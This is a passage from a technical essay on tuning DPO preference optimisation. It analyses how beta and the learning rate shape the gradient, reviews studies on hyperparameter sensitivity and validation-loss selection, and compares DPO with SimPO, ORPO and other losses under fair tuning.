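For one preference pair, let $m = h_w - h_l$ be the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. It is zero at the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are identical, and grows as the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one. The loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$, and its gradient with respect to the model's parameters θ is

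$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\underbrace{\beta}_{\text{scale}}\;\underbrace{\sigma(-\beta m)}_{\text{weight}}\;\Big[\underbrace{\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}_{\text{raises the chosen response}} - \underbrace{\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}_{\text{lowers the rejected response}}\Big].$$

The bracketed expression sets the direction of the update and contains neither β nor the reference model. SFT on the chosen responses would use only the expression's first term.

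The weight from the previous section is the probability that the rejected response is the better one, under the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta h$ as the reward. It starts at 0.5 and rises if the model ranks the rejected response above the preferred one. Rafailov and colleagues also trained a summarisation model with an older objective that pushes the two probabilities apart in the same way but lacks this weight. Some of that model's summaries consisted almost entirely of the word "when". Without the weight, training keeps lowering the probability of rejected responses long after the model has learned to avoid them.

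β appears twice, as a factor in front and inside the weight. Inside the weight, it determines how large the gap must become before a pair stops mattering. The weight falls to 0.1 when $e^{\beta m} = 9$, or $m = \ln 9 / \beta$. That is about 22 nats (units of natural logarithm) at β = 0.1 and about 220 nats at β = 0.01. For responses of 200 tokens, 22 nats is a shift of about 12% in each token's probability relative to the other response, while 220 nats makes each token about three times as probable. The table gives the weight and the whole push, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, at several gaps.

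| Gap $m$ (nats) | Weight, β = 0.1 | Weight, β = 0.01 | Push, β = 0.1 | Push, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.0050 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.027 | 0.0048 |
| 22 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.010 | 0.0045 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.38 | 0.0007 | 0.0038 |
| 220 | about 0 | 0.10 | about 0 | 0.0010 |

At the start of training, the DPO gradient on a preference pair is ten times larger with β = 0.1 than with β = 0.01. The two gradients become equal when the policy's log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses is about 31 nats wider than the reference model's. Beyond that, the gradient is larger with β = 0.01.

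β also affects where training would settle if it ran forever. Suppose the data contain the same pair many times, and annotators preferred response A three times out of four. The loss is then lowest when $\sigma(\beta m) = 0.75$, which puts the gap at $\ln 3/\beta$, or 11 nats at β = 0.1 and 110 at β = 0.01. This is the sense in which a small β loosens the tie to the reference model. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, argue instead that β merely rescales the gradient and doesn't move the points where training settles. Their argument cancels the β in front but overlooks the one inside the weight, and the example with divided annotators is a counterexample.

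### Why the two settings need a joint search

In plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each update is the learning rate times the gradient, so the β that multiplies the DPO gradient acts as part of the learning rate. Halving β halves the first step. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) measured this on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. With the learning rate fixed, the size of the first gradient was proportional to β to within about 2% over a twentyfold range of β.

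In Kruzhilov's runs, the smallest β values left the model close to where it started. If β only controlled how strongly the model is tied to the reference model, those values would have let it drift furthest. Drift first rose with β and then fell, with a final KL divergence of 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01.

Kruzhilov explains the shape with a simple stopping rule. Suppose a pair stops moving the model once its push drops below some tolerance τ. Setting $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m) = \tau$ and solving for the gap gives

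$$m^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\Big(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\Big), \qquad \beta > 2\tau.$$

When β is below 2τ, the push starts at β/2, which is under the tolerance τ, so the pair never moves the model. As β increases beyond 2τ, the final gap rises to a peak at β ≈ 4.6τ and then declines. Kruzhilov estimated τ at about 0.0006 from the same runs that the formula was meant to explain, so the good fit is not an independent test. The tolerance reflects several things, including gradient noise, learning-rate decay and run length, so the peak should appear at a different β if the learning rate changes.

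Most preference training uses Adam or its variant AdamW instead of SGD, and this changes the picture. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient, $\hat a$, and of the squared gradient, $\hat b$, and takes the step

$$-\eta\,\frac{\hat a}{\sqrt{\hat b} + \delta},$$

where η is the learning rate and δ is a tiny constant, $10^{-8}$ by default. If every gradient is multiplied by a constant $c$, then $\hat a$ becomes $c\,\hat a$ and $\sqrt{\hat b}$ becomes $c\sqrt{\hat b}$, and the constant cancels, as Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, point out for the case where δ is zero. The β in front is just such a constant.

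The cancellation fails only when the gradients are so small that δ matters. In Kruzhilov's runs, the average gradient per parameter at the first step was about 0.008 times β. At β = 0.01, this average is thousands of times larger than δ, though individual parameters can have much smaller gradients. Kruzhilov also found the weak updates under AdamW, but only at very small β.

Adam can't cancel the β inside the weight, because changing it affects some pairs' weights more than others. Suppose a batch has one new pair, with a gap of 0, and one that the model has already learned, with a gap of 22 nats. At β = 0.1 the learned pair has a fifth of the new pair's weight, and at β = 0.01 it has nine tenths. Adam rescales the batch's combined gradient, which doesn't change these proportions. If all the weights shrank together, Adam would partly undo that, because it divides by the recent size of the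 gradient.

Under Adam, the learning rate mostly determines how quickly the gaps grow, and β determines how large they can become before pairs stop contributing much to the gradient. The effect of each depends on the other. If a low learning rate leaves the typical gap at 5 nats when training ends, the weights at that point are 0.38 for β = 0.1 and 0.49 for β = 0.01, so the choice of β makes little difference. If a higher learning rate raises the typical gap to 50 nats with β = 0.01, the weights at that gap are 0.007 for β = 0.1 and 0.38 for β = 0.01. A researcher who tries several values of β at too low a learning rate may conclude that β hardly matters, fix it at a poor value, and then raise the learning rate to a level where it does matter.

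### How much the score can vary

Mahadik and colleagues measured the combined effect of learning rate and β over 142 DPO runs. The main series used five Qwen3 base models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each model went through the same SFT and then DPO on 258,622 pairs from Dolci-Instruct-DPO, a dataset made for the Olmo 3 models. Each run made one pass over the data, about 2,031 AdamW updates.

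The researchers tried the same nine settings on every model, combining learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶ with β values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. They then added settings for each model size, including lower learning rates for the three larger models, for totals of 10, 10, 18, 15 and 17 settings across the five sizes.

They scored the models on eleven benchmarks. Four were chat tests graded by a language model: MT-Bench, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and an Elo rating from matches against models in the Chatbot Arena pool. The other seven, such as GSM8K and the commonsense test HellaSwag, were static benchmarks that need no judge. Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B separately graded the same chat responses, and the main results use the Qwen grades.

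The 295-point Elo gap mentioned in the previous section separates the best and worst of 16 settings for the 4-billion-parameter model. The best setting would win an estimated 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO's 176-point gain over the SFT model corresponds to a 73.3% win rate. The worst settings scored below the SFT model. If the 176-point gain came from the best setting, the worst was about 119 points below SFT, and a researcher who tried only that setting would have concluded that DPO was harmful.

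Mahadik and colleagues trained each setting with only one seed, so some of that spread is luck. If all 16 settings were equally good and their scores differed only by normally distributed noise, we would expect the best and worst to be about 3.5 standard deviations apart. For noise alone to explain the full range, its standard deviation would have to be about 84 Elo points, which is implausibly large because it is nearly half of the whole gain from DPO. It is much more plausible that noise decides the order of two neighbouring settings.

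To compare tests with different scales, the researchers converted each score into standard deviations from the average over that model's settings. They then averaged these values over the chat tests, the static tests or all eleven. If $Z_i$ is the result for setting $i$, its normalised regret is

$$\text{Regret}_i = \frac{\max_j Z_j - Z_i}{\max_j Z_j - \min_j Z_j}.$$

The best setting has a regret of 0 and the worst a regret of 1. Regret shows where a setting falls between the best and worst results but not how far apart those results are, so a regret of 1 can mean a loss of a few points or a very large drop in performance.

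The best setting depended on the model and the kind of test. In the table, learning rates are in units of 10⁻⁶, and an asterisk marks a learning rate at the edge of the range for that model.

| Model | Best on chat tests | Best on static tests | Best on all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8*, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.04 | 4, β = 0.01 |
| 1.7B | 4, β = 0.02 | 8*, β = 0.01 | 8*, β = 0.01 |
| 4B | 0.4*, β = 0.01 | 2, β = 0.01 | 2, β = 0.01 |
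| 8B | 0.4*, β = 0.01 | 4*, β = 0.01 | 1, β = 0.01 |
| 14B | 0.4, β = 0.01 | 4*, β = 0.02 | 0.4, β = 0.01 |

On the chat tests, the best learning rate was twenty times lower at 4 billion parameters than at 0.6 billion. For the three larger models, the best learning rate on the static tests was five or ten times higher than on the chat tests. The static column is less reliable because the static tests gave inconsistent rankings of the settings. Depending on the model, the average rank correlation between two static tests ranged from −0.10 to 0.27, compared with 0.47 to 0.84 between two chat tests. A setting that improves the mathematics score may well lower the score on another static test, and averaging the scores hides this.

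Many of the best settings lie at an edge of the grid. The lowest β in the study, 0.01, gave the best results on all eleven tests at every model size, so the true optimum may be lower. In the search described in the previous section, Pan and colleagues chose a β of 0.005 for DPO on both base models. The main grids also leave out the common default of β = 0.1, since they stop at 0.04, or 0.08 for the 4-billion-parameter model. The 295-point spread therefore comes from a fairly narrow range of β, and it could have been wider if the grids had included 0.1.

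### Validation loss as a guide

The way to choose between settings that takes the least computation is to compute the DPO loss on preference pairs held out from training, which requires no generating or judging of text. Mahadik and colleagues tried this with 1,300 pairs. The setting with the lowest loss had a mean regret of 0.50 on the static tests, 0.62 on the chat tests, and 0.53 on all eleven tests. Across all sizes, the rank correlation between a low loss and a good score was between 0.10 and 0.18.

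The mean regret of 0.62 includes a regret of 1 for the smallest model, but the two judges disagreed about that model's settings, so it is unclear which was worst. Without that model, the mean is still just over 0.5, which makes choosing by loss about as good as choosing a setting halfway between the best and the worst.

The loss depends on the gap $m$ only through the product $\beta m$, so losses at different β are on different scales. For a pair with a gap of 20 nats, the loss is 0.60 at β = 0.01 and 0.37 at β = 0.04, even though the model's probabilities are the same. A researcher who picks the lowest loss will therefore favour a large β whenever the gaps are similar. Conversely, Kruzhilov found SGD runs with nearly identical loss curves whose KL divergence from the reference model differed several-fold, because a larger learning rate had made up for a smaller β.

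Fixing β removes the problem of incompatible scales, but the evidence still doesn't support using the loss to choose a learning rate. Mahadik and colleagues ranked the learning rates by loss separately at each β and compared the rankings with the score on all eleven tests. The correlations, from the smallest model to the largest, were −0.67, 0.33, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.67. These numbers are rough because each β had only a few learning rates. Another candidate is reward accuracy, the share of pairs for which $h_w$ exceeds $h_l$, which doesn't depend on the scale of β. Measured on the training pairs, it ranked the learning rates almost perfectly for the two smallest models (0.95 and 1.00) but badly for the others (−0.23, −0.40 and 0.11).

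A likely reason is that both measures use responses that someone else wrote. They check whether the model gives a higher probability to the chosen response than to the rejected one, while a chat test grades the model's own responses. Liao and colleagues saw the same mismatch with Mistral 7B. Their training curves and held-out results looked alike across settings, but MT-Bench scores varied sharply. For DPO, β = 0.01 scored relatively well, while the other values scored much worse, some of them below the SFT model.

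An earlier set of runs by Mahadik and colleagues somewhat weakens the case against validation loss. They used an automatic search to minimise the loss over 20 trials for each model, with learning rates up to about 5 × 10⁻⁵. On the static tests, the setting with the lowest loss had a mean regret of only 0.16 and was the best setting at 4 and 14 billion parameters. On the chat tests, its mean regret was 0.39, and it ranked 16th out of 18 at 1.7 billion parameters and 16th out of 19 at 4 billion. The two sets of runs started from differently trained SFT models and covered different ranges, so their regrets aren't directly comparable. Validation loss may still be a usable guide for static benchmarks in some set-ups, but in both sets of runs it did poorly on chat tests, which most papers on new preference methods rely on.

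### Moving settings to another model or dataset

On the chat tests, settings that were good for a small model tended to be bad for a large one. Across the nine shared settings, every rank correlation between a small and a large model was negative, from −0.13 to −0.72. Correlations were positive between models of similar size: 0.70 for the two smallest and between 0.48 and 0.82 among the three largest. Tuning on a small model and reusing the result on a large one would save most of the compute, but it would have been unreliable here.

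The best settings didn't always transfer between models of similar size either. On all eleven tests, the best shared setting was the same at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ with β at 0.01. That setting's regret was 0.997 at 4 billion, practically the worst of the nine, but only 0.29 at 8 billion. Either the best settings really do vary this irregularly with size, or a single seed isn't enough to rank nine settings reliably. Repeating these nine runs with new seeds at 4 and 8 billion parameters would help show which explanation is right.

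Model family also mattered. Mahadik and colleagues ran the same nine settings on three Llama models and compared each with the nearest Qwen3 model. The settings ranked in a similar order for the smallest pair (0.67) but tended toward the opposite order for the two larger pairs (−0.67 and −0.40). Three pairs are too few to estimate how often the order changes between families, and the study can't establish whether the best learning rate also falls with size outside Qwen3.

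The researchers tested the effect of the data by repeating the nine settings on UltraFeedback for all five Qwen3 sizes, starting from the same SFT models. They then took the best setting on each dataset and looked up its regret on the other. Learning rates are again in units of 10⁻⁶.

| Model | Best on Dolci | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret of the Dolci setting on UltraFeedback | Regret of the UltraFeedback setting on Dolci |
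|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the two largest models, the best of the nine settings on each dataset was the worst on the other. This result is the strongest evidence against reusing settings, because researchers often keep the same model size and change the dataset.

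The best learning rate may differ between Dolci and UltraFeedback largely because the training runs differed in length. UltraFeedback supplied 60,000 pairs, so one pass took about 469 updates, against 2,031 for Dolci, and a shorter run needs larger steps to move the model equally far. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the product of the best learning rate and the number of updates is almost the same on both datasets, 0.0020 for Dolci and 0.0019 for UltraFeedback. For the smaller models, an equal product on UltraFeedback would require a learning rate above the highest one in the grid, which was the one that performed best. Run length doesn't explain the change in β from 0.01 to 0.04 as simply. Training on a 60,000-pair sample of Dolci would separate the effect of run length from that of the data's content. The distinction matters little to someone reusing a setting, since a new dataset usually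 differs in size as well as content.

### Choosing from partial runs

A short run on the actual model and data was a better guide to the best settings than a finished run on another model. Mahadik and colleagues saved their models during training and compared how the settings ranked at each point with how they ranked at the end. After 600 updates, about 30% of the run, the rank correlation on all eleven tests was 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.63 from the smallest model to the largest. At 4 billion parameters, the leading setting at that point was also the best at the end. For the Llama models, choosing the leading setting after about 20% of the run gave the best one at 3 and 8 billion parameters, but one with a regret of 0.145 at 1 billion.

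Early results aren't consistent enough to support a fixed rule. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, the ranking of settings on chat tests after 96 updates had a correlation of only 0.08 with the final ranking. After 144 updates, the correlation was 0.72. It is safer to use early results to drop the clearly bad settings and then finish training with more than one of the rest.

Even so, stopping the weaker runs early saves more than half the training compute. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on Dolci took about 105 GPU-hours per setting on Nvidia H100s, so nine full runs would take about 950. Running all nine to 30% and finishing the best two takes the equivalent of 4.1 full runs, or about 430 GPU-hours, plus the compute needed to test the partly trained models.

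Software that picks each new setting based on earlier results can beat random search, but only with a large enough budget. Mahadik and colleagues simulated four such methods on surfaces interpolated from their runs. Most beat random search when the budget was eight times the duration of a full run, with two runs in parallel, but none did with compute for only about two full runs.

### Baselines with copied settings

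Many DPO settings in use today come from the first DPO paper. Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1 (0.5 for summarisation), a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, batches of 64 pairs and the RMSprop optimiser, on models with at most 6 billion parameters. They wrote that they "did not meaningfully tune" β for summarisation and might be underestimating DPO there. These values were reasonable for a demonstration, but the paper gives no evidence that they were the best even for its own tasks.

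A new paper may take its DPO settings from an earlier one but tune its own method on its own data. If the model, data, run length and test are the same, and the earlier researchers searched properly, the copied settings are as good as new ones. If the data or the model has changed, we can no longer assume that DPO is near its peak score. Copying can't raise DPO above its peak, so any error favours the new method. The error may be zero, as it was between the two datasets at 0.6 billion parameters, or as large as the gap in score between the best and worst settings in the grid.

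Copying a search range is better than copying a single setting, but the range can still be wrong for the new runs. Liao and colleagues gave their baselines the same search protocol as the SimPO paper, with β at 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 for DPO and learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. They trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback for one pass, in batches of 128. Mahadik and colleagues also trained on UltraFeedback for one pass with that batch size, and at 8 billion parameters their best learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁶, four times the highest rate Liao and colleagues tried. Their model was a Qwen3 rather than a Llama or a Mistral, so this doesn't prove that the DPO baseline was too weak, but it is a reason to try higher learning rates and see whether DPO improves. This would take a modest amount of compute, because all nine UltraFeedback runs at 8 billion parameters took 169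 GPU-hours to train and 86 to evaluate.

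## Whether newer offline objectives beat DPO when every method is tuned

In 2024, Meng and colleagues reported that SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and by up to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard. Each figure is the largest gain across four set-ups, and the two come from different models. Two set-ups started with a base model, ran SFT on UltraChat dialogues and then trained on UltraFeedback pairs. The other two started with a released instruction-tuned model and used new pairs. The model wrote five responses to each prompt, and a small ranking model picked the best and the worst to form a pair.

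| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, SimPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 15.1 | 21.5 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 18.2 | 22.0 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 32.6 | 33.8 |

SimPO is ahead in every row, so the claim doesn't depend on a chance result from one model. It is unclear whether DPO was near its peak score.

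### How SimPO's developers tuned DPO

Meng and colleagues took tuning more seriously than most. They warned that earlier researchers may have underestimated its importance, "potentially leading to suboptimal baseline results", and they searched four learning rates from $3 \times 10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ separately for every method. DPO also had three values of β, for a total of 12 combinations, while SimPO had two values of β and six of the margin γ, for a total of 48.

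If every combination was run, SimPO's extra tries raised its expected best score, but not by enough to explain its lead on AlpacaEval 2. The expected best of 48 normal draws is 2.23 standard deviations above the mean, against 1.63 for 12 draws, a difference of 0.6. For that difference to produce even SimPO's smallest lead, 3.8 points, the scores would need a standard deviation of more than 6 points across settings.

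The ranges searched are a bigger worry than the number of settings tried. Meng and colleagues tried no β below 0.01 for DPO, although they saw AlpacaEval 2 scores improve as β fell in the Mistral base set-up. SimPO's range may have been too narrow as well. Its best β on both instruction-tuned models was 2.5, the higher of the two values tried, and Meng and colleagues note in a footnote that a β of 10 did better in some set-ups, such as the instruction-tuned Llama. Better settings might therefore have raised either method's score.

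In the same experiments, R-DPO, which adds a length penalty to DPO, was the only one of the seven methods besides DPO and SimPO to beat DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 in any set-up. Its lead was at most 2.3 points. IPO, KTO, CPO and ORPO trailed DPO in all four set-ups.

Meng and colleagues encouraged other researchers to adopt their four set-ups. Those who do can rerun DPO or copy its published score. Copying saves compute and keeps the starting model and data the same, but it fixes the baseline at the best of 12 settings with β no lower than 0.01. A new loss that scored 21 on the Llama base model would beat the published DPO score by almost 3 points, though DPO might also reach 21 with a smaller β. The copied score also comes from someone else's evaluation run, so differences in the judge or the software could contribute to the gap.

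### Eight losses with a wider search

Gorbatovski and colleagues ran a search that reached much smaller values of β. They compared eight losses, four pairwise (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) and four pointwise (ASFT, APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO). The last three use DPO's log-ratios $h_w$ and $h_l$:

| Loss | Formula for one pair |
|---|---|
| APO-Zero | $-\sigma(\beta h_w) + \sigma(\beta h_l)$ |
| NCA | $-\log \sigma(\beta h_w) - \tfrac12 \log \sigma(-\beta h_w) - \tfrac12 \log \sigma(-\beta h_l)$ |
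| Cal-DPO | $-\log \sigma(h_w - h_l) + \big(h_w - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2 + \big(h_l + \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$ |

It is fair to call Cal-DPO pointwise, even though its first term depends only on the gap, because its squared terms dominate in practice. At the β that worked best on the larger Llama model, 0.0003, the squared terms pull $h_w$ towards 1,667 nats and $h_l$ towards −1,667, with a gradient thousands of times larger than the first term can produce.

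In the main experiments, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B with SFT on UltraChat, then with one pass over UltraFeedback in batches of 128, much like Meng and colleagues' base set-ups. They also trained the 3B model to summarise Reddit posts, repeated the UltraFeedback runs with Mistral 7B, and trained two Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. They planned to try at least six values of β and four learning rates for each loss. The project took about 651 GPU-days.

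The researchers searched the methods less evenly than they had planned. On the Llama models, they skipped the lowest learning rate for DPO and IPO because both got worse as the rate fell. For SimPO on the 8B model, they used a single learning rate and kept γ at half of β. In the table of 8B results, the number of runs is how many combinations of settings they list, and learning rates are in units of $10^{-7}$. Brackets show the standard error for AlpacaEval 2 and the 95% interval for Arena-Hard.

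| Loss | Runs | Best rate and β | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18 | 10, 0.003 | 26.8 (0.8) | 23.7 (1.3) | 19.0 (17.1–20.8) |
| IPO | 18 | 10, 0.001 | 28.2 (0.8) | 24.4 (1.3) | 19.1 (17.5–20.6) |
| SimPO | 7 | 6, 1.0 | 27.7 (0.8) | 25.6 (1.3) | 21.5 (19.6–23.4) |
| ORPO | 24 | 5, 0.5 | 28.3 (0.7) | 28.6 (1.3) | 20.9 (18.9–22.9) |
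| APO-Zero | 28 | 3, 0.003 | 23.2 (0.8) | 19.0 (1.2) | 17.3 (15.5–19.1) |
| NCA | 36 | 3, 0.0003 | 23.2 (0.8) | 18.7 (1.2) | 15.1 (13.6–16.7) |
| Cal-DPO | 24 | 3, 0.0003 | 23.2 (0.8) | 18.9 (1.2) | 15.2 (13.7–16.8) |
| ASFT | 24 | 7, 0.1 | 20.8 (0.8) | 16.3 (1.1) | 13.5 (11.9–15.0) |

DPO's best β was 0.003 here and 0.005 for Mistral 7B, both below the range Meng and colleagues searched. IPO's equivalent parameter, which they call τ, worked best at 0.001 on both models, a tenth of the lowest value they tried. IPO widens the gap between the two log-ratios up to 50 nats when τ is 0.01, and up to 500 when it is 0.001.

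The two Llama base set-ups are similar enough to compare each rival's lead over DPO:

| Loss | Lead on AlpacaEval 2, Meng and colleagues | Lead on AlpacaEval 2, Gorbatovski and colleagues | Lead on Arena-Hard, Meng and colleagues | Lead on Arena-Hard, Gorbatovski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | +3.8 | +0.8 | +7.5 | +2.5 |
| IPO | −3.8 | +1.4 | +1.9 | +0.1 |
| ORPO | −6.0 | +1.4 | −5.1 | +1.9 |

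On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, the scores of the four pairwise losses spanned 9.8 points in the first study and 1.4 in the second. SimPO's lead over DPO shrank because DPO's gain over the SFT model rose from 12.0 to 16.6 points, while SimPO's rose only from 15.8 to 17.4. I wouldn't attribute all of this to tuning, because the second study used Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 3 and its SFT model scored higher. But the second study's search included DPO's best β, which the first had missed, and that is a more obvious reason for DPO to gain on SimPO than a better starting model.

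### Did anything beat DPO?

Gorbatovski and colleagues summarize their results by saying that after tuning, "all methods perform similarly or worse than DPO". This seems odd at first, because DPO has the lowest score of the four pairwise losses in all three columns of their 8B table.

Most of these gaps are within the noise. ORPO's length-controlled lead of 1.4 points has a standard error of about 1.05, if we treat the two errors as independent. SimPO's 2.5-point lead on Arena-Hard is closer to statistical significance but doesn't reach it. The exception is ORPO's 4.9-point lead on the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate, which has a standard error of about 1.8. Answer length probably explains much of that lead. Controlling for length raises DPO's score by 3.1 points and lowers ORPO's by 0.3, as we'd expect if DPO's answers were shorter.

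The summary holds up better on the other tasks. On the 3B model, DPO had the highest length-controlled score, 11.4, and the other seven methods scored between 10.3 and 11.2. In the summarisation runs, models trained with seven of the losses won between 90.2% and 92.6% of 500 comparisons with the reference summaries, and the ASFT model won 87.2%. The standard error at that level is about 1.3 points, and a task where nearly every method wins about 90% of comparisons can't separate them anyway. On mathematics, DPO had the highest average over six tests at 7 billion parameters (30.2%) and tied with ORPO at 14 billion (32.8%).

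The losses also differed in reliability, which the peak scores don't show. When the researchers averaged each loss's three best settings on the 8B model, DPO scored 26.2, IPO 27.1, SimPO 27.0 and ORPO 25.7. ORPO had the highest peak but the lowest average because its second and third settings averaged only 24.4, against 25.8 for DPO's. Someone who can do only a few runs may therefore get better results with DPO, even though ORPO's best run was slightly ahead. That run may also have been lucky, since the researchers chose settings by the same AlpacaEval 2 score that they reported. They also found that the losses with a reference model were less prone to collapse when the learning rate was too high for β.

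### A difference that survived tuning

On the 8B model, methods with pairwise losses still outscored those with pointwise losses, by an average of 5.1 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, 7.4 on its raw win rate and 4.9 on Arena-Hard. To test whether the pairwise or pointwise label mattered, Gorbatovski and colleagues considered all 70 ways to split the eight methods into two groups of four and counted how many gave a gap at least this large. Only the real split did, so the p-value was 1/70, or 0.014, the smallest this test can give. On the 3B model, the gap in length-controlled score was only 0.5 points (p = 0.057).

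Uneven search effort can't explain the result, because it favored the pointwise losses, which had 24 to 36 runs each, compared with 7 to 24 for the pairwise ones. A more serious objection is that APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO all did best at the lowest learning rate tried, so they might have improved with a lower one. DPO and IPO did best at the highest rate tried.

The best evidence comes from comparing ORPO with ASFT, which differ only in that ORPO is pairwise and ASFT is pointwise. The best learning rate and β for each method fell inside the search range, so neither result suggests that a better setting was missed. ORPO scored 7.4 points higher on both length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a gap of about seven standard errors on AlpacaEval 2.

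The mathematics runs also favored the pairwise losses, though less strongly. At 7 billion parameters the two groups overlapped. At 14 billion, the pairwise losses averaged between 31.5% and 32.8% and the pointwise ones between 30.8% and 31.0%. When the researchers put the scoring function of another method, AlphaPO, into both kinds of loss, the pairwise version led by 0.2 points on the smaller model and 2.4 on the larger. These tests have correct answers, so a judge's preference for a certain style can't explain the difference.

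Gorbatovski and colleagues explain the gap by how the losses treat a prompt's overall score level. Some prompts give both responses a high score, others give both a low one. If we add the same constant to both, a pairwise loss doesn't change, because the constant cancels in $r_w - r_l$. A pointwise loss does change. For ASFT with β at 1, the derivative with respect to such a shift is

$$\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l) - 1,$$

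which is zero only when the two probabilities add up to 1. If both are 1/3, the derivative is −1/3, and the loss falls when the model raises both scores together. This does nothing for the ranking. A model with limited capacity then has to spend some of it on moving the overall level.

To test the idea, the researchers trained tiny networks to rank pairs of numbers. When the scores had no prompt-specific level, all the losses reached the same accuracy. When they added 0.9 to both scores for half of the prompts, the pointwise losses fell behind in networks with three hidden units. With one unit, the losses were hard to tell apart, and with more than four, the networks solved the task under every loss.

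The mathematics of the shift is sound, and the toy result fits it. I find the extension to language models less convincing. The researchers liken the 3B chat runs to the one-unit network, the 8B runs to the three-unit network, and the summarisation runs to the networks with more than four units. They made these matches after seeing the scores, and almost any pattern across sizes would fit one of the three regimes. Training a much larger model on UltraFeedback would be a stronger test, because the gap should close if the explanation is right.

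### When the challenger needs tuning

Two changes, neither of them to the learning rate, moved ORPO from six points behind DPO to slightly ahead in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The published method trains a base model in one stage, with an SFT term and a preference term in the same loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested whether ORPO needs the SFT term, using Llama 3.1 8B and only UltraFeedback data.

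| Training | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|
| One stage from the base model, with the SFT term | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| After a separate SFT stage, with the SFT term | 13.4 | 11.4 |
| After a separate SFT stage, without the SFT term | 24.1 | 16.4 |

DPO scored 23.4 in the same set-up. ORPO scored almost nine points lower when run as published, but roughly matched DPO when given a separate SFT stage and trained without the SFT term. Meng and colleagues started ORPO from an SFT model but kept the SFT term. This corresponds to the middle row and probably explains much of ORPO's poor performance in their study.

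The second change was to multiply the log-odds in ORPO and ASFT by β, which neither method originally had. Setting β to 1 restores the original preference terms. In the main 8B experiments, tuning β raised ORPO by 3.46 points and ASFT by 8.27. Without this tuning, ORPO would have scored about 24.8, two points below DPO instead of 1.4 above, and ASFT would have trailed DPO by 14 points instead of 6. In the summarisation runs, the gains were 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 for ASFT.

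The gradients suggest why ASFT gained so much more. With $p$ as the length-normalised probability from the earlier table of losses, ASFT pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with weights

$$\text{up: } \frac{\beta\,(1-\sigma(\beta o_w))}{1-p_w}, \qquad \text{down: } \frac{\beta\,\sigma(\beta o_l)}{1-p_l}, \qquad o = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

When both responses in a pair have $p = 1/3$, setting β = 1 gives an upward weight of 1 and a downward weight of 0.5, so the model mostly imitates the chosen response, as it did in SFT. At β = 0.1, the best value on the 8B model, the downward weight is 93% of the upward one, so the loss contrasts the two responses. ORPO uses one shared factor for both directions, so changing β can't change their relative weight.

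Whether this still counts as tuning ORPO is debatable. Dropping one term of a loss and adding a parameter to the other changes the method, so the result in the 8B table isn't for the ORPO that its developers published. Gorbatovski and colleagues say they made the changes to allow a consistent comparison, not to propose new methods. They establish that log-odds work about as well as log-ratios in a pairwise loss. The 14.8 is the relevant figure for how the original one-stage recipe performs.

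### Twenty variants without tuning

Li reached an even more sceptical conclusion from a very different experiment, which compared DPO with 19 variants on a single task, GSM8K, using five seeds per method and no tuning. The starting model was the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. DPO averaged 49.8%. Eleven variants scored higher and eight lower, but after a correction for the number of tests, only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was 11.5 points worse.

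Li writes that each variant ran at its "published default hyperparameters". For SimPO, the paper's settings table gives β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. That γ is within the range Meng and colleagues recommend, but their β is 2.0 to 2.5. The table covers a smaller comparison of eight algorithms in the same paper, so the 20-variant runs could have used other values. However, SimPO's scores in the two experiments were almost the same, at 38.7% and 38.2%.

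The combination matters more than either number. SimPO's loss compares β times the gap in average log-probability per token, $d$, with the margin γ. The model reaches the margin when $\beta d = \gamma$:

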